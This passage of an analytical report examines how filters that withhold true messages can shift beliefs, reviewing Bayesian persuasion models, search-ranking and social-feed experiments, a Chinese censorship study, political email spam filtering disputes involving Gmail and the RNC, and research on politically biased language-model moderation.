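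The example assumes that the reports are independent. Newspapers often copy each other, so ten real reports usually contain less evidence than ten independent ones, and losing three may matter less. The example also assumes that readers apply Bayes' rule exactly, which few people do.

### Influence over readers who know the rules

An operator that publishes its rules can still influence informed readers, even if they correct for those rules. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can influence even a perfectly rational receiver who knows exactly how the sender chose the information.

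In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

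The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminated defendant has a one-half probability of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

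What limits the prosecutor is that a rational receiver's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with:

Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is the judge's starting belief, μ is a belief she may hold after hearing the outcome, and τ(μ) is how often she ends up holding it. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor cannot make the judge more suspicious of defendants on average. He gains because her decision changes at 50%, so he brings her belief to exactly 50% as often as possible and makes her certain of innocence in the other cases, where she would have acquitted anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain like this whenever the receiver would not already do what the sender wants and a small change in her belief would not change her decision.

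A filter's rule set resembles the prosecutor's investigation, because the operator fixes it before the messages arrive. But the limit on average beliefs holds only for readers who know the rules. In the policy example, the filter lowers the unaware reader's belief whenever it removes a critical report and never raises it, so the reader's average belief falls below the starting 50%. An operator can therefore mislead unaware readers on average, but can only change which beliefs informed readers hold and how often they hold them.

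### When censorship is the best strategy

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, asked when a sender who could choose any way of informing people would do best by withholding some of the information. In one application, a government decides which newspapers may publish. Each newspaper has its own standard, and it endorses the government if the government's quality is above that standard and criticises it otherwise.

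Suppose the government's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and nearly all citizens will support it if they expect its quality to be at least 60. With a free press, they learn the truth and support it 40% of the time. With no press, they expect a quality of 50 and never support it. Now suppose the government bans every newspaper whose standard for endorsing it is above 20. If its quality is below 20, the remaining newspapers still reveal this. Otherwise they all endorse it, so citizens know only that its quality is between 20 and 100. That averages 60, so they support it. The government therefore has their support 80% of the time, even though they know which newspapers it has banned and draw the right conclusions.

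Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind, which lets the worst news through and blurs everything above a cutoff, is the sender's best option for every starting belief if and only if the sender's benefit is "S-shaped". This means that each improvement in the audience's opinion is worth more to the sender than the last up to some point, and less than the last after it. If the government cares only about how many people support it, its benefit has this shape when citizens' demands cluster around a single typical level, with fewer people at the extremes.

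They also prove that a government should censor more when it cares less about citizens' welfare or when the public becomes friendlier to it. If citizens in the example required a quality of only 55, the government could ban every newspaper with a standard above 10 and have their support 90% of the time. This implies that users' goodwill is poor protection against the operator of a persuasion filter, who can hide more from people who already partly agree with what the operator is promoting.

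The result depends on the government choosing its policy before it knows its own quality. Kolotilin and colleagues note that if it could choose afterwards, citizens would learn its quality. A government of excellent quality would let every newspaper publish, so citizens would take any silence as a bad sign. A merely good government would then also prefer openness, and so on down the scale. Economists call this process unravelling, and it requires people to notice the silence. When a filter blocks messages without a notice, its user usually can't tell a blocked report from one that nobody wrote.

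These models describe what a calculating sender could achieve, not how filter operators behave. They also assume that people can't find the missing information elsewhere. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real operator could change beliefs.

### Experiments on search order

Search engines mostly demote results instead of removing them, but people trust higher results more and choose them more often, so a page that drops far enough loses most of its readers. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants named their preferred candidate, read about the candidates on a mock search engine, and then chose again. They all saw the same results, but in different orders. The researchers concluded that biased rankings could shift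 the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups.

Epstein has since brought the finding considerable political attention, including through his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *America's Digital Shield* (2023). But the computer scientist Katharina Zweig reexamined the vote counts in *Watching the watchers* and found the headline figures much too high.

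In the first experiment, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. Among the 34 people whose search results favoured candidate A, the number supporting her rose from 8 to 22. Among the 34 whose results favoured B, the number supporting him rose only from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains (15) and divided them by the combined number of original supporters (31) to get 48%. As Zweig points out, a search engine can favour only one of two rivals at a time, so the combined gain makes no sense as an estimate of its possible effect on an election. In a larger online version with the same politicians, 25% of one group moved to A and 13% of the other moved to B, but 6% of the control group also moved to A.

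The Indian experiment was more realistic because it took place just before an actual election, with 2,150 voters who knew the three candidates and cared about the result. The favoured candidate gained 29 votes out of 709 in one group, 16 out of 688 in the second and 32 out of 753 in the third, or between 2% and 4% of each group. Epstein and Robertson's own measure gave 10.6%. They reached the widely quoted 20% by leaving out people who moved away from the favoured candidate, on the assumption that a real search engine could identify such people and not show them the biased results. The 80% figure, also widely quoted, came from one of many subgroups they examined, and with enough subgroups some will show a large effect by chance.

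Zweig accepts that the effect exists and that 2% to 4% could decide a close election. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication of the original study, reports that others have fully or partly replicated the result many times. These replications support the claim that the order of search results matters, but they don't answer Zweig's objection to how Epstein and Robertson calculated the size of the effect.

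In the online experiment, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate, on average, than those who missed it. The reason is unclear, but people who read more closely might be both more likely to notice the bias and more affected by what they read. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people discount a slanted selection as soon as they notice the slant.

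### Experiments on social media feeds

In a laboratory, researchers control everything that participants read about a candidate. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a much smaller change during people's ordinary use of X, formerly Twitter. They built a browser extension that intercepted a person's feed and rearranged it within seconds, without the company's involvement.

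The study's extension was close to a persuasion filter that demotes posts. A language model compared each political post with eight written categories, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased judgement of politicised facts. The extension treated a post as polarising if it matched at least four. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

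The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. According to the researchers, three years of growing hostility between the parties had produced a shift of about 2 degrees. People also felt less angry and less sad while reading the calmer feed, but this did not last beyond the study.

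About three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had installed the extension themselves. The extension had no measurable effect on how much they used the site or how often they liked and reposted. A company could therefore probably make such a change without losing much business and without many users noticing. The model rated posts on hostility, not accuracy. A post accusing the other party's leader of a crime could match four categories and still be accurate, and the filter would then demote true information to produce warmer feelings.

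*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a feed selected by the company's algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks, so some kept the feed they already had and others switched.

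Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party did not change. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions.

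The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and cut posts from news organisations from about 27% of the feed to 11%. Gauthier and colleagues could not separate the effects of these two changes, so their result does not show what removal does by itself. It does suggest that the effect went only one way because people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. The researchers caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study could not measure.

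That would also help explain the best-known null result in this field. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise it, the change altered how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the sites, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This is evidence that switching an algorithm off after years of use does little to reverse whatever influence it had. It is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, though many people read it that way. If filters work the same way, people who stop using one may keep the opinions and reading habits they formed while using it.

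### Lifting a filter in China

The closest thing to a test of filtering across most of a person's news comes from China, where the state blocks many foreign news sites. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Chen and Yang could see which foreign sites these students visited.

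Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a video service activated theirs. Of those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

A second group received the same tool and four months of encouragement. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had little effect. The researchers then offered $2.50 for each correct answer in four short quizzes, which students could answer only by visiting the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site and kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

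The students who read the foreign news changed their beliefs a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 10, they trusted the central government 1.58 points less than students who had not read it. They expected the economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, about 0.9 points less than the others expected. Among the others, 21.1% planned to attend graduate school abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who read the news. Across all the outcomes together, the typical student encouraged to read it moved from the 47th percentile of the participants to the 55th.

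Chen and Yang do not equate these changes with greater accuracy. The encouraged students, who had gained access to one newspaper's selection of stories in addition to the state's, became slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts of American growth moved further from the actual figure.

More than 99% of the students knew that the Chinese internet was censored. They were much like the reader in the policy example, who knows that a filter removes critical reports but not how many. That reader should be able to correct for most of the bias, but the students corrected for much less because they underestimated how much the blocked sites would add to what they already knew. Chen and Yang connect this with the economist Benjamin Enke's laboratory finding that people neglect what is missing from the evidence they see.

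People sometimes react when they notice a removal. When China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 over its coverage of the country's leaders, the students who noticed spent much more time reading it. But news of what the censors had hidden spread slowly. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

### Why some effects are large and others small

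The results look inconsistent when set side by side. They use different scales, so the last column shows only roughly how the effects compare.

| Study | What changed | For how long | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, unfamiliar politicians, online | Order of search results | One search session | 13% or 25% of the group, depending on the candidate |
| Epstein and Robertson, Indian election | Order of search results | One search session | 2% to 4% of each group |
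| Piccardi and colleagues | Position or number of hostile posts in one feed | 7 days | 2 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | All of one feed | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | All of one feed | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Chen and Yang, access and quizzes | Access to blocked foreign sites | 18 months | Trust in government down 1.58 points out of 10 |

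Much of the difference comes from what people already knew. Epstein and Robertson used the same method in both experiments in the table, and the effect was several times smaller when voters knew the candidates. Bayes' rule predicts this. Suppose the reader in the policy example had already seen six more critical reports than favourable ones before the filter started, which puts the odds of harm at about 11 to 1. This reader would put the probability of harm at 96% after seeing all ten new reports, and at 88% if the filter removed three. The filter therefore lowers this reader's estimate by 8 points, compared with 29 for the undecided reader.

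The other main difference is how much of a person's information the researchers or the censor controlled. In the search experiments, researchers controlled nearly everything participants read about two strangers. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of posts that made up about a tenth of one site's feed, while their participants went on watching television and talking to friends. One outside source can undo a good part of a filter's effect. In the policy example, if a colleague mentions one of the three missing reports, the unaware reader goes from 40% back to 50%. The Chinese state controls far more of what its citizens can easily read, and when Chen and Yang's students began to read what it blocks, their views changed more than those of X's users.

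The measured effect also depends on what a study asks and when. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions shifted on Ukraine and the Trump investigations, which were in the news at the time, but not on party loyalty, which people form over many years. A study that measured only party loyalty would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. The search experiments asked for people's preferences immediately after they finished reading, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

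I expect a persuasion filter's influence to follow the same pattern. It should be weak on subjects people know well or hear about from many sources, and strongest on new or obscure ones, such as a local candidate, an unfamiliar medicine or a company's first scandal.

### Years with one trusted assistant

None of these studies measures what happens when one assistant screens most of a person's mail, news and search results for years. Chen and Yang's study comes closest in length and breadth, but it lifted a filter that students had lived with and knew the state ran. People might well behave differently with a filter they chose and that protects them from fraud every week.

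The experiments in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* gave undecided voters biased answers through a search engine's answer box or a simulation of Amazon's Alexa. These formats are closer to how people use an assistant than a page of links is. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can shift opinions by increasing amounts. Neither laboratory study reproduces long-term use of a single product.

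In such a relationship, a reader could become almost certain of something false after reading only true reports, as in the example of the hundred reports. That is a worst case, since it requires the filter to cover every source and the reader never to suspect anything. People also learn about a harmful policy by living under it, and they may stop trusting an assistant once they catch it hiding something important. But the Chinese students had good reason to suspect that they were missing something, and they mostly did not look for it.

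To settle how removing true messages changes what people believe, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different removal rules, follow them for years, and record everything each assistant withheld. Outsiders would struggle to do this. Piccardi and colleagues could rearrange the posts that X delivered to a browser, but they had no access to the full set from which X had chosen them, so when they needed extra posts they had to take them from other participants' feeds. An operator can keep a complete record and compare rule sets on its own users whenever it likes.

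## How filters decide what to block, and what email spam shows about their errors

A filter can remove more of one side's messages than the other's, as in the policy example, without its operator planning it. Email spam filters provide the best record of how this happens.

### Scores, thresholds and rare manipulation

If a classifier's score is a good estimate of the probability p that a message is manipulative, the best threshold depends only on how harmful the two kinds of mistake are. Call the harm from blocking a legitimate message B and the harm from delivering a manipulative one D. Blocking then does expected harm of (1 − p) × B and delivering does p × D, so the operator should block when

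p > B / (B + D)

An operator that considers blocking a legitimate message nine times as harmful as letting a manipulative one through should block only messages that are more than 90% likely to be manipulative. Data can't show whether nine is the right number, and senders would probably choose a higher number than recipients would.

Suppose people send 100,000 messages about a proposed airport, and 2,000 are manipulative. The filter catches 95% of the manipulative messages. The other 98,000 are legitimate, half from supporters of the airport and half from opponents. The planning inquiry closes on Friday, so opponents write more about deadlines and last chances. Manipulative messages use the same phrases, so the filter wrongly blocks 4% of the opponents' legitimate messages, compared with 2% of the supporters'.

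| | Sent | Blocked | Blocked at a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,715 |
| Legitimate, from supporters | 49,000 | 980 | 210 |
| Legitimate, from opponents | 49,000 | 1,960 | 490 |
| Manipulative share of everything blocked | | 39% | 71% |

The filter classifies 95% of the manipulative messages and 97% of the legitimate ones correctly, yet three in five of the messages it blocks are legitimate. This happens because legitimate messages outnumber manipulative ones by 49 to 1, so the 3% of legitimate messages that it wrongly blocks outnumber all the manipulative messages.

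Ordinary spam is much easier to filter because it is so common. Google (2022) told the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, that roughly half of all email is spam. With the same error rates, a filter screening 100,000 emails would block 47,500 spam emails and 1,500 legitimate ones, so about 3% of what it blocked would be legitimate. An operator with a good record on spam could therefore build an equally accurate manipulation filter and still find that much of what it blocks is honest.

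Raising the threshold helps a good deal. The last column of the table shows the results of raising it until the filter blocks 1% of the opponents' legitimate messages, assuming that scores in all three groups follow bell curves of the same width. The filter then misses another 185 manipulative messages but delivers 2,240 more legitimate ones. However, the opponents' relative disadvantage grows slightly, from losing twice as many messages as the supporters to losing 2.3 times as many, because the same gap between two bell curves produces a larger ratio of blocked messages the further out the threshold lies.

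The operator could even out the losses by setting a higher blocking threshold for opponents. It would then have to identify which side each writer is on, and it would sometimes deliver an opponent's message while blocking a supporter's message with the same score.

People who accuse a filter of bias may mean several things. They may mean unequal outcomes, where one side loses a larger share of its messages. They may mean unequal treatment, where the filter would have judged the same message differently had it come from the other side. Or they may mean intent, where the operator chose or kept a rule in order to hurt one side. The airport filter produces unequal outcomes, although it treats both sides equally and nobody at the operator has a view on the airport.

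### What a spam filter looks at

In the 1990s, email administrators fought spam with improvised keyword filters and argued about the rules in public technical forums, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). By the early 2010s, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled a substantial share of the world's email. None of them explains in detail how its filter works.

Google described to the FEC the main signals Gmail uses to filter mail. They include the sender's network address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail (shown that it really comes from the domain it names), and what users do. When a user moves a message to the spam folder, later mail from that sender will generally go there too, and when a user adds a sender to their contacts, that sender's mail will generally reach the inbox. Gmail also learns from its users collectively, so a sender whom many people report will have trouble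 reaching others. Google said that its filters block nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and that it doesn't exempt its own bulk mail, such as YouTube's.

Whether a filter blocks an email therefore depends in large part on the sender's history rather than the text. A campaign could send a fair and accurate appeal to a badly maintained mailing list, and most copies could end up in spam folders.

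### Campaign email in the 2020 election

The best-known count of a filter's political errors is in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The four computer scientists, from North Carolina State University, created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed every account to emails from the two presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, with slightly more Democrats than Republicans. The accounts received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

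The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched to see what the filters did by default. Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam and 8.2% of those from left-wing candidates. Outlook marked 95.8% of left-wing emails and 75.4% of right-wing ones. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for left-wing emails than for right-wing ones. Each service treated its 22 accounts in much the same way, and the account holders' invented age, sex and ethnicity made no difference.

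The share of right-wing email that Gmail marked as spam rose as the election approached, while the share of left-wing email it marked stayed under 15%. Gmail tended to mark a larger share of a party's email as spam in weeks when that party sent more, and the correlation was similar for the right (0.44) and the left (0.45). The filter may have been reacting to heavy mailing or to the complaints it provoked.

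On the remaining 12 accounts per service, the researchers imitated users. Reading every email changed almost nothing. Moving email between folders every five days had a large effect on Gmail:

| Gmail accounts | Left-wing email marked as spam | Right-wing email marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Researchers moved all inbox email to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Researchers moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

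So a Gmail user who wanted the Republican emails could get nearly all of them after a few corrections. The same corrections reduced Outlook's figures by only 5 points for the left and 8.3 for the right. Only four accounts on each service received each kind of handling, so these numbers are less certain than the baseline ones. As Iqbal and colleagues point out, people seldom open their spam folders, so few undecided voters would make the corrections.

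### What the researchers could and could not match

These outcomes are unequal. To find out whether the filters also treated the parties unequally, the researchers would ideally have had candidates from both parties send identical emails. They couldn't arrange that, so they used a statistical technique called propensity score matching.

For Gmail, they first fitted a model that used an email's measurable features to estimate the probability that it came from the right. They then paired each right-wing email with the left-wing email whose probability was closest and discarded any email without a close enough partner. This produced two groups with very similar features. If the features include everything besides politics that influences the filter, any remaining difference in spam rates comes from politics.

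One version used features of an email's form, such as its length, readability, capital letters, links and images. Six others used counts of words typical of particular campaign topics. Gmail's gap between the parties narrowed by 17.1% and 16.2% for two groups of topics, but stayed above 40 points in every version. It narrowed because Gmail had sent almost all the Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and there were few Democratic emails on those topics to pair with them.

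The method has a serious gap, though, because Iqbal and colleagues had no data on senders' reputations or on how often other people had reported them. They knew only the network address of the server that sent each email. They left this out because over 80% of each party's email came through four large marketing services, and they reasoned that no filter would mark an email as spam just for using one. But a marketing service sends email for many clients, and Gmail also evaluates each client's own domain.

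Suppose two campaigns send nearly identical appeals, and recipients have reported the Republican campaign's emails as spam ten times as often as the Democratic campaign's. The researchers' method would pair the two appeals and attribute any difference in how Gmail treated them to politics. The study therefore doesn't support its conclusion that a sender's affiliation appears to play some role in how the filter classifies an email. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledged that the filters might have learned from some voters' spam reports and then treated other voters' mail the same way. They also said they had no reason to believe the companies had created the differences deliberately.

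Google made much the same criticism of the matching. It also objected to the small number of accounts, but that matters little for the baseline result because the 22 accounts agreed so closely. A stronger objection is that the untouched accounts lacked the contacts and habits that Gmail learns from in ordinary use. Google had complaint data that could have settled the question of treatment, but in its reply to the FEC it explained only in general terms how the filter worked.

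### Later counts and the case of WinRed

In March 2024, an email-marketing review site ran a smaller version of the study. In *US Email Politics*, Phillips and Brandl (2024) subscribed 28 accounts on seven services to emails from 185 candidates and collected 4,161 messages. For the three services that both studies covered, the table shows how much larger the share of Republican mail marked as spam was than the Democratic share. A minus sign means that the Democratic share was larger.

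| Service | Gap in 2020 (points) | Gap in 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 59.4 | 5.9 |
| Outlook | −20.4 | −15.5 |
| Yahoo | −14.2 | 16.0 |

Gmail still marked a larger share of Republican than Democratic emails as spam (10.6% against 4.7%), but most Republican mail now reached the inbox. Yahoo's lean had reversed. AOL leaned against Republicans by 22.2 points, and the Swiss service Proton leaned against Democrats by 28.9. These figures are rough, because the study collected only 917 Republican emails, or about 130 per service, and 1,405 of its 3,056 Democratic emails came from Joe Biden's campaign. Still, the leans vary widely between services and can reverse within four years, so they look more like side effects of mailing practices and filter updates than a settled political preference. Phillips and Brandl found, for example, that a welcome email from Donald Trump's campaign had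 failed an authentication check.

The conservative site Townhall (2026) reported a less reassuring count by Inbox.GOP, which says spam filters are biased against Republicans. Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 campaign emails and found that filters had flagged over half of the Republican ones. Like the 2020 study, this raw count doesn't show why the filters flagged those emails.

Much of the recent argument concerns WinRed, which processes online donations for Republican campaigns, as ActBlue does for Democratic ones. After the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Google about Gmail's treatment of WinRed's messages, the journalist Brian Krebs asked companies that track spam what they had seen. These companies run spamtraps, addresses that nobody uses and that never sign up for anything, so bulk mail sent to them suggests that the sender bought or scraped its list. According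 to Krebs on Security (2025), WinRed's emails hit the traps of the Estonian company Koli-Lõks far more often than ActBlue's did, and the number of hits nearly quadrupled in the last week of July 2025. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, said that its traps showed the same pattern and that SURBL was not concerned with what the emails said.

This is good evidence that Republican mail could fare worse under a rule that applies equally to both parties. But it concerns one platform in 2025, so it can't establish why Gmail treated candidates' mail as it did in 2020. A rule about WinRed's domain also affects only one party, because only Republicans use WinRed. If a blocklist's maintainer lists that domain by mistake, or because of one careless client, every campaign that links to it suffers, and the result is partisan even though the maintainer never considered party.

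Spam filtering may have cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million in 2025, according to an estimate by Lars Powell (University of Alabama) and Cameron Ellis (University of Iowa). They compared first-time donations through WinRed with normal levels during two periods of heavy filtering. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026), in the New York Post, reported that donations fell by 83% on Outlook from February to April, and by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo from 30 June to 15 September. The second period ended the day Google stopped using a blocklist that the newspaper said was wrongly flagging emails.

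That comes to about $823 per missing donation, which seems high for small online gifts unless the figure includes what new donors would have given later. The estimate also depends on what the researchers took as normal. But the fall happened on three competing services at once, as one would expect if they relied on the same list or on similar signals. In that case, a choice of email provider might give a sender little protection.

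The Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* accepts for the sake of argument that the filters were reacting to WinRed's behaviour, but objects that a few companies still hold unaccountable power over political communication. This is a better complaint than the accusation of partisan bias, because it would hold even if the filters had made no mistakes.

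### The election commission and the courts

Republicans first took the matter to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), where the argument was about intent. In April 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees filed a complaint that relied on the study by Iqbal and colleagues. They argued that Google had made illegal corporate contributions to Biden and other Democrats by suppressing Republican mail.

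The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023. Under American law, a company makes a contribution only if it acts for the purpose of influencing an election. In the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023), the commissioners accepted that Google ran its spam filter for commercial reasons, to make Gmail more useful. They said this would settle the case even if the study was rigorous enough to prove that the filter affected the parties unequally. They also noted that Google had not explained in any detail why the effect occurred. Muhammad Shahzad, who co-wrote the study, had told the Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed".

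In October 2022 the RNC also sued Google in a federal court in California. It alleged that, starting in December 2021, the share of its emails reaching Gmail inboxes had collapsed at the end of every month, when it usually raised the most money. Over the following months Google offered several explanations, including user complaints, frequent mailing and an authentication fault, but the RNC's contractors disputed each of them. Google's training on good mailing practice improved the RNC's results in general, but the monthly collapse continued.

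The RNC had also run a test in which it sent two versions of an email from the same sender, differing only in their links to its donation page. One version reached inboxes at the normal rate, and almost every copy of the other went to spam. This test came closer than anything in the academic study to directly measuring how the filter treated Republican email. The result went against the RNC because, as Judge Daniel Calabretta reasoned, a filter hostile to Republicans would have caught both versions. The RNC's lawyer conceded the point.

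Calabretta dismissed the suit in 2023, in a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*. He relied mainly on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability when they block objectionable material in good faith. He held that a company can reasonably treat mass marketing email as objectionable even if the recipient once signed up for it. He considered good faith a fairly close question, but called the claim of political animus "pure speculation". He thought it more plausible that Gmail had picked up its political lean from its users, since Iqbal and colleagues had found that Gmail responded to users' actions much faster than its rivals did.

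The RNC returned with new allegations that the collapses had stopped once it sued, even though it sent more email before the November election, and that Google's own data put its complaint rate within the suggested limits. This time the court rejected the Section 230 defence but dismissed the case because the alleged facts did not satisfy the California laws the RNC had invoked. The law professor Eric Goldman, who recounts this in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), thinks the court was wrong about Section 230 and that the evidence of partisan bias was never credible.

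On 16 January 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), largely because the RNC sends email to Gmail users but does not use Gmail itself. The RNC had argued that Google was a common carrier, like a railway, with duties towards those whose messages it carries. The judges doubted that common carrier law covers email. Even if it does, they said, filtering is a service that Google provides to its users, and the RNC had never sought to use Google's services. The claim under California's civil rights law failed because the RNC had neither dealt with Gmail nor intended to sign up. The judges also refused to impose a duty of care towards senders, since it might discourage useful spam filtering. They would not order Google to change anything, because by the RNC's own account the problem had stopped in October 2022.

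The ruling is not a binding precedent and concerns only California law. The case ended before any court examined evidence about how Gmail's filter had handled the RNC's mail. Under the ruling's reasoning, neither senders nor users could easily bring a case over a persuasion filter that blocked messages outright and left no notice. A sender usually has the stronger motive to complain and is more likely to notice a fall in responses, but has no relationship with the operator. The user has that relationship but often doesn't know that anything is missing.

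### An exemption for campaign mail

In 2022, during these disputes, Google asked the FEC for permission to run a pilot in which mail from federally registered political committees would initially skip Gmail's usual spam filter. Each user would instead see a notice with the choice to keep receiving the sender's messages or not. Under the request, which the FEC published, every email would also need a one-click unsubscribe link, and Gmail would still filter for phishing, malware and illegal content.

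More than 2,700 members of the public wrote to oppose the plan, and one supported suspending the filters. Doyle reported in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* that the commission approved it when one Democrat joined its three Republicans. The Democrat, Dara Lindenbaum, said she did not want to vote for it but thought the law allowed it, because the change would affect both parties equally. Some Republicans complained that users could opt out too easily. The pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Google said the RNC never signed up.

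Google revived the idea for the 2026 midterm elections with a programme that started on 8 September. Candidates, parties and political action committees must register the domain they send from and keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.3%. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) adds that Google averages this rate over 14 days and requires senders to authenticate their mail. A campaign that sends a million emails can therefore receive just under 3,000 complaints and stay in the programme.

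According to a New York Times report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), members of a Google programme would find it easier to bypass the spam filter. The Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the programme a "VIP lane" and suspected that Google had given in to a false story about bias. A Google spokesperson replied that the programme was meant to bring people the emails they want and would leave them in control of their inboxes.

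An advantage of the complaint limit is that senders can read it in advance and check whether they meet it. It treats both parties alike, though their outcomes may still differ. The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott told the newspaper that her party might now learn whether its emails went to spam because of politics or because of poor mailing practices. But whether a campaign meets the limit depends on who complains. Opponents could push it over 0.3% by subscribing in large numbers and reporting everything it sent. Google was accused of treating the two parties unequally, and its response treats campaigns differently from all other senders, since a charity or a local pressure group with the same complaint rate can't join.

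### Language models as judges of political messages

A persuasion filter built on a language model would give the wording of a message much more weight than a spam filter does. Whether a party's messages were blocked would then depend less on how carelessly it managed its mailing lists and more on its writing style and any tendency in the model to judge the same tactic differently based on who uses it.

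Campaign fundraising would be an early test. Iqbal and colleagues took their list of topics from an analysis of more than 105,000 campaign emails. According to the title of that analysis, manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails. If so, manipulation would be far more common in this kind of mail than in the airport example, and a filter that correctly applied strict rules would block much of what both parties send. If one party used such tactics more, the filter should block more of that party's mail. A difference in blocking rates is therefore weak evidence of error unless someone has independently judged which messages were manipulative, and people of different parties may not agree on that.

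In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's verdicts depend on the political viewpoint it adopts. They gave six language models short descriptions of 200,000 imaginary people and had the models answer a political questionnaire as each person. They then kept the roles with the most extreme answers and asked the models, still in role, to classify hateful text and memes.

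Overall accuracy hardly changed, but roles with different politics differed in how readily they labelled content as harmful. Roles from the same side also agreed with each other more than with the other side, especially in the larger models. In a further test on political material, the models tended to defend their role's perspective and play down harm involving opposing views. An operator could presumably introduce such a political lean by adding a paragraph to a model's instructions, and a check of overall accuracy would not detect it.

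These roles were deliberately extreme, so the experiment does not show that a model without one leans either way. Other evidence on that point is mixed. Civelli and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues, who found that models pick up political leanings from their training text and then treat different identity groups unequally. They also cite researchers who found that a model's apparent politics can shift with small changes in a question's wording. A model's answers to a political questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how it will moderate.

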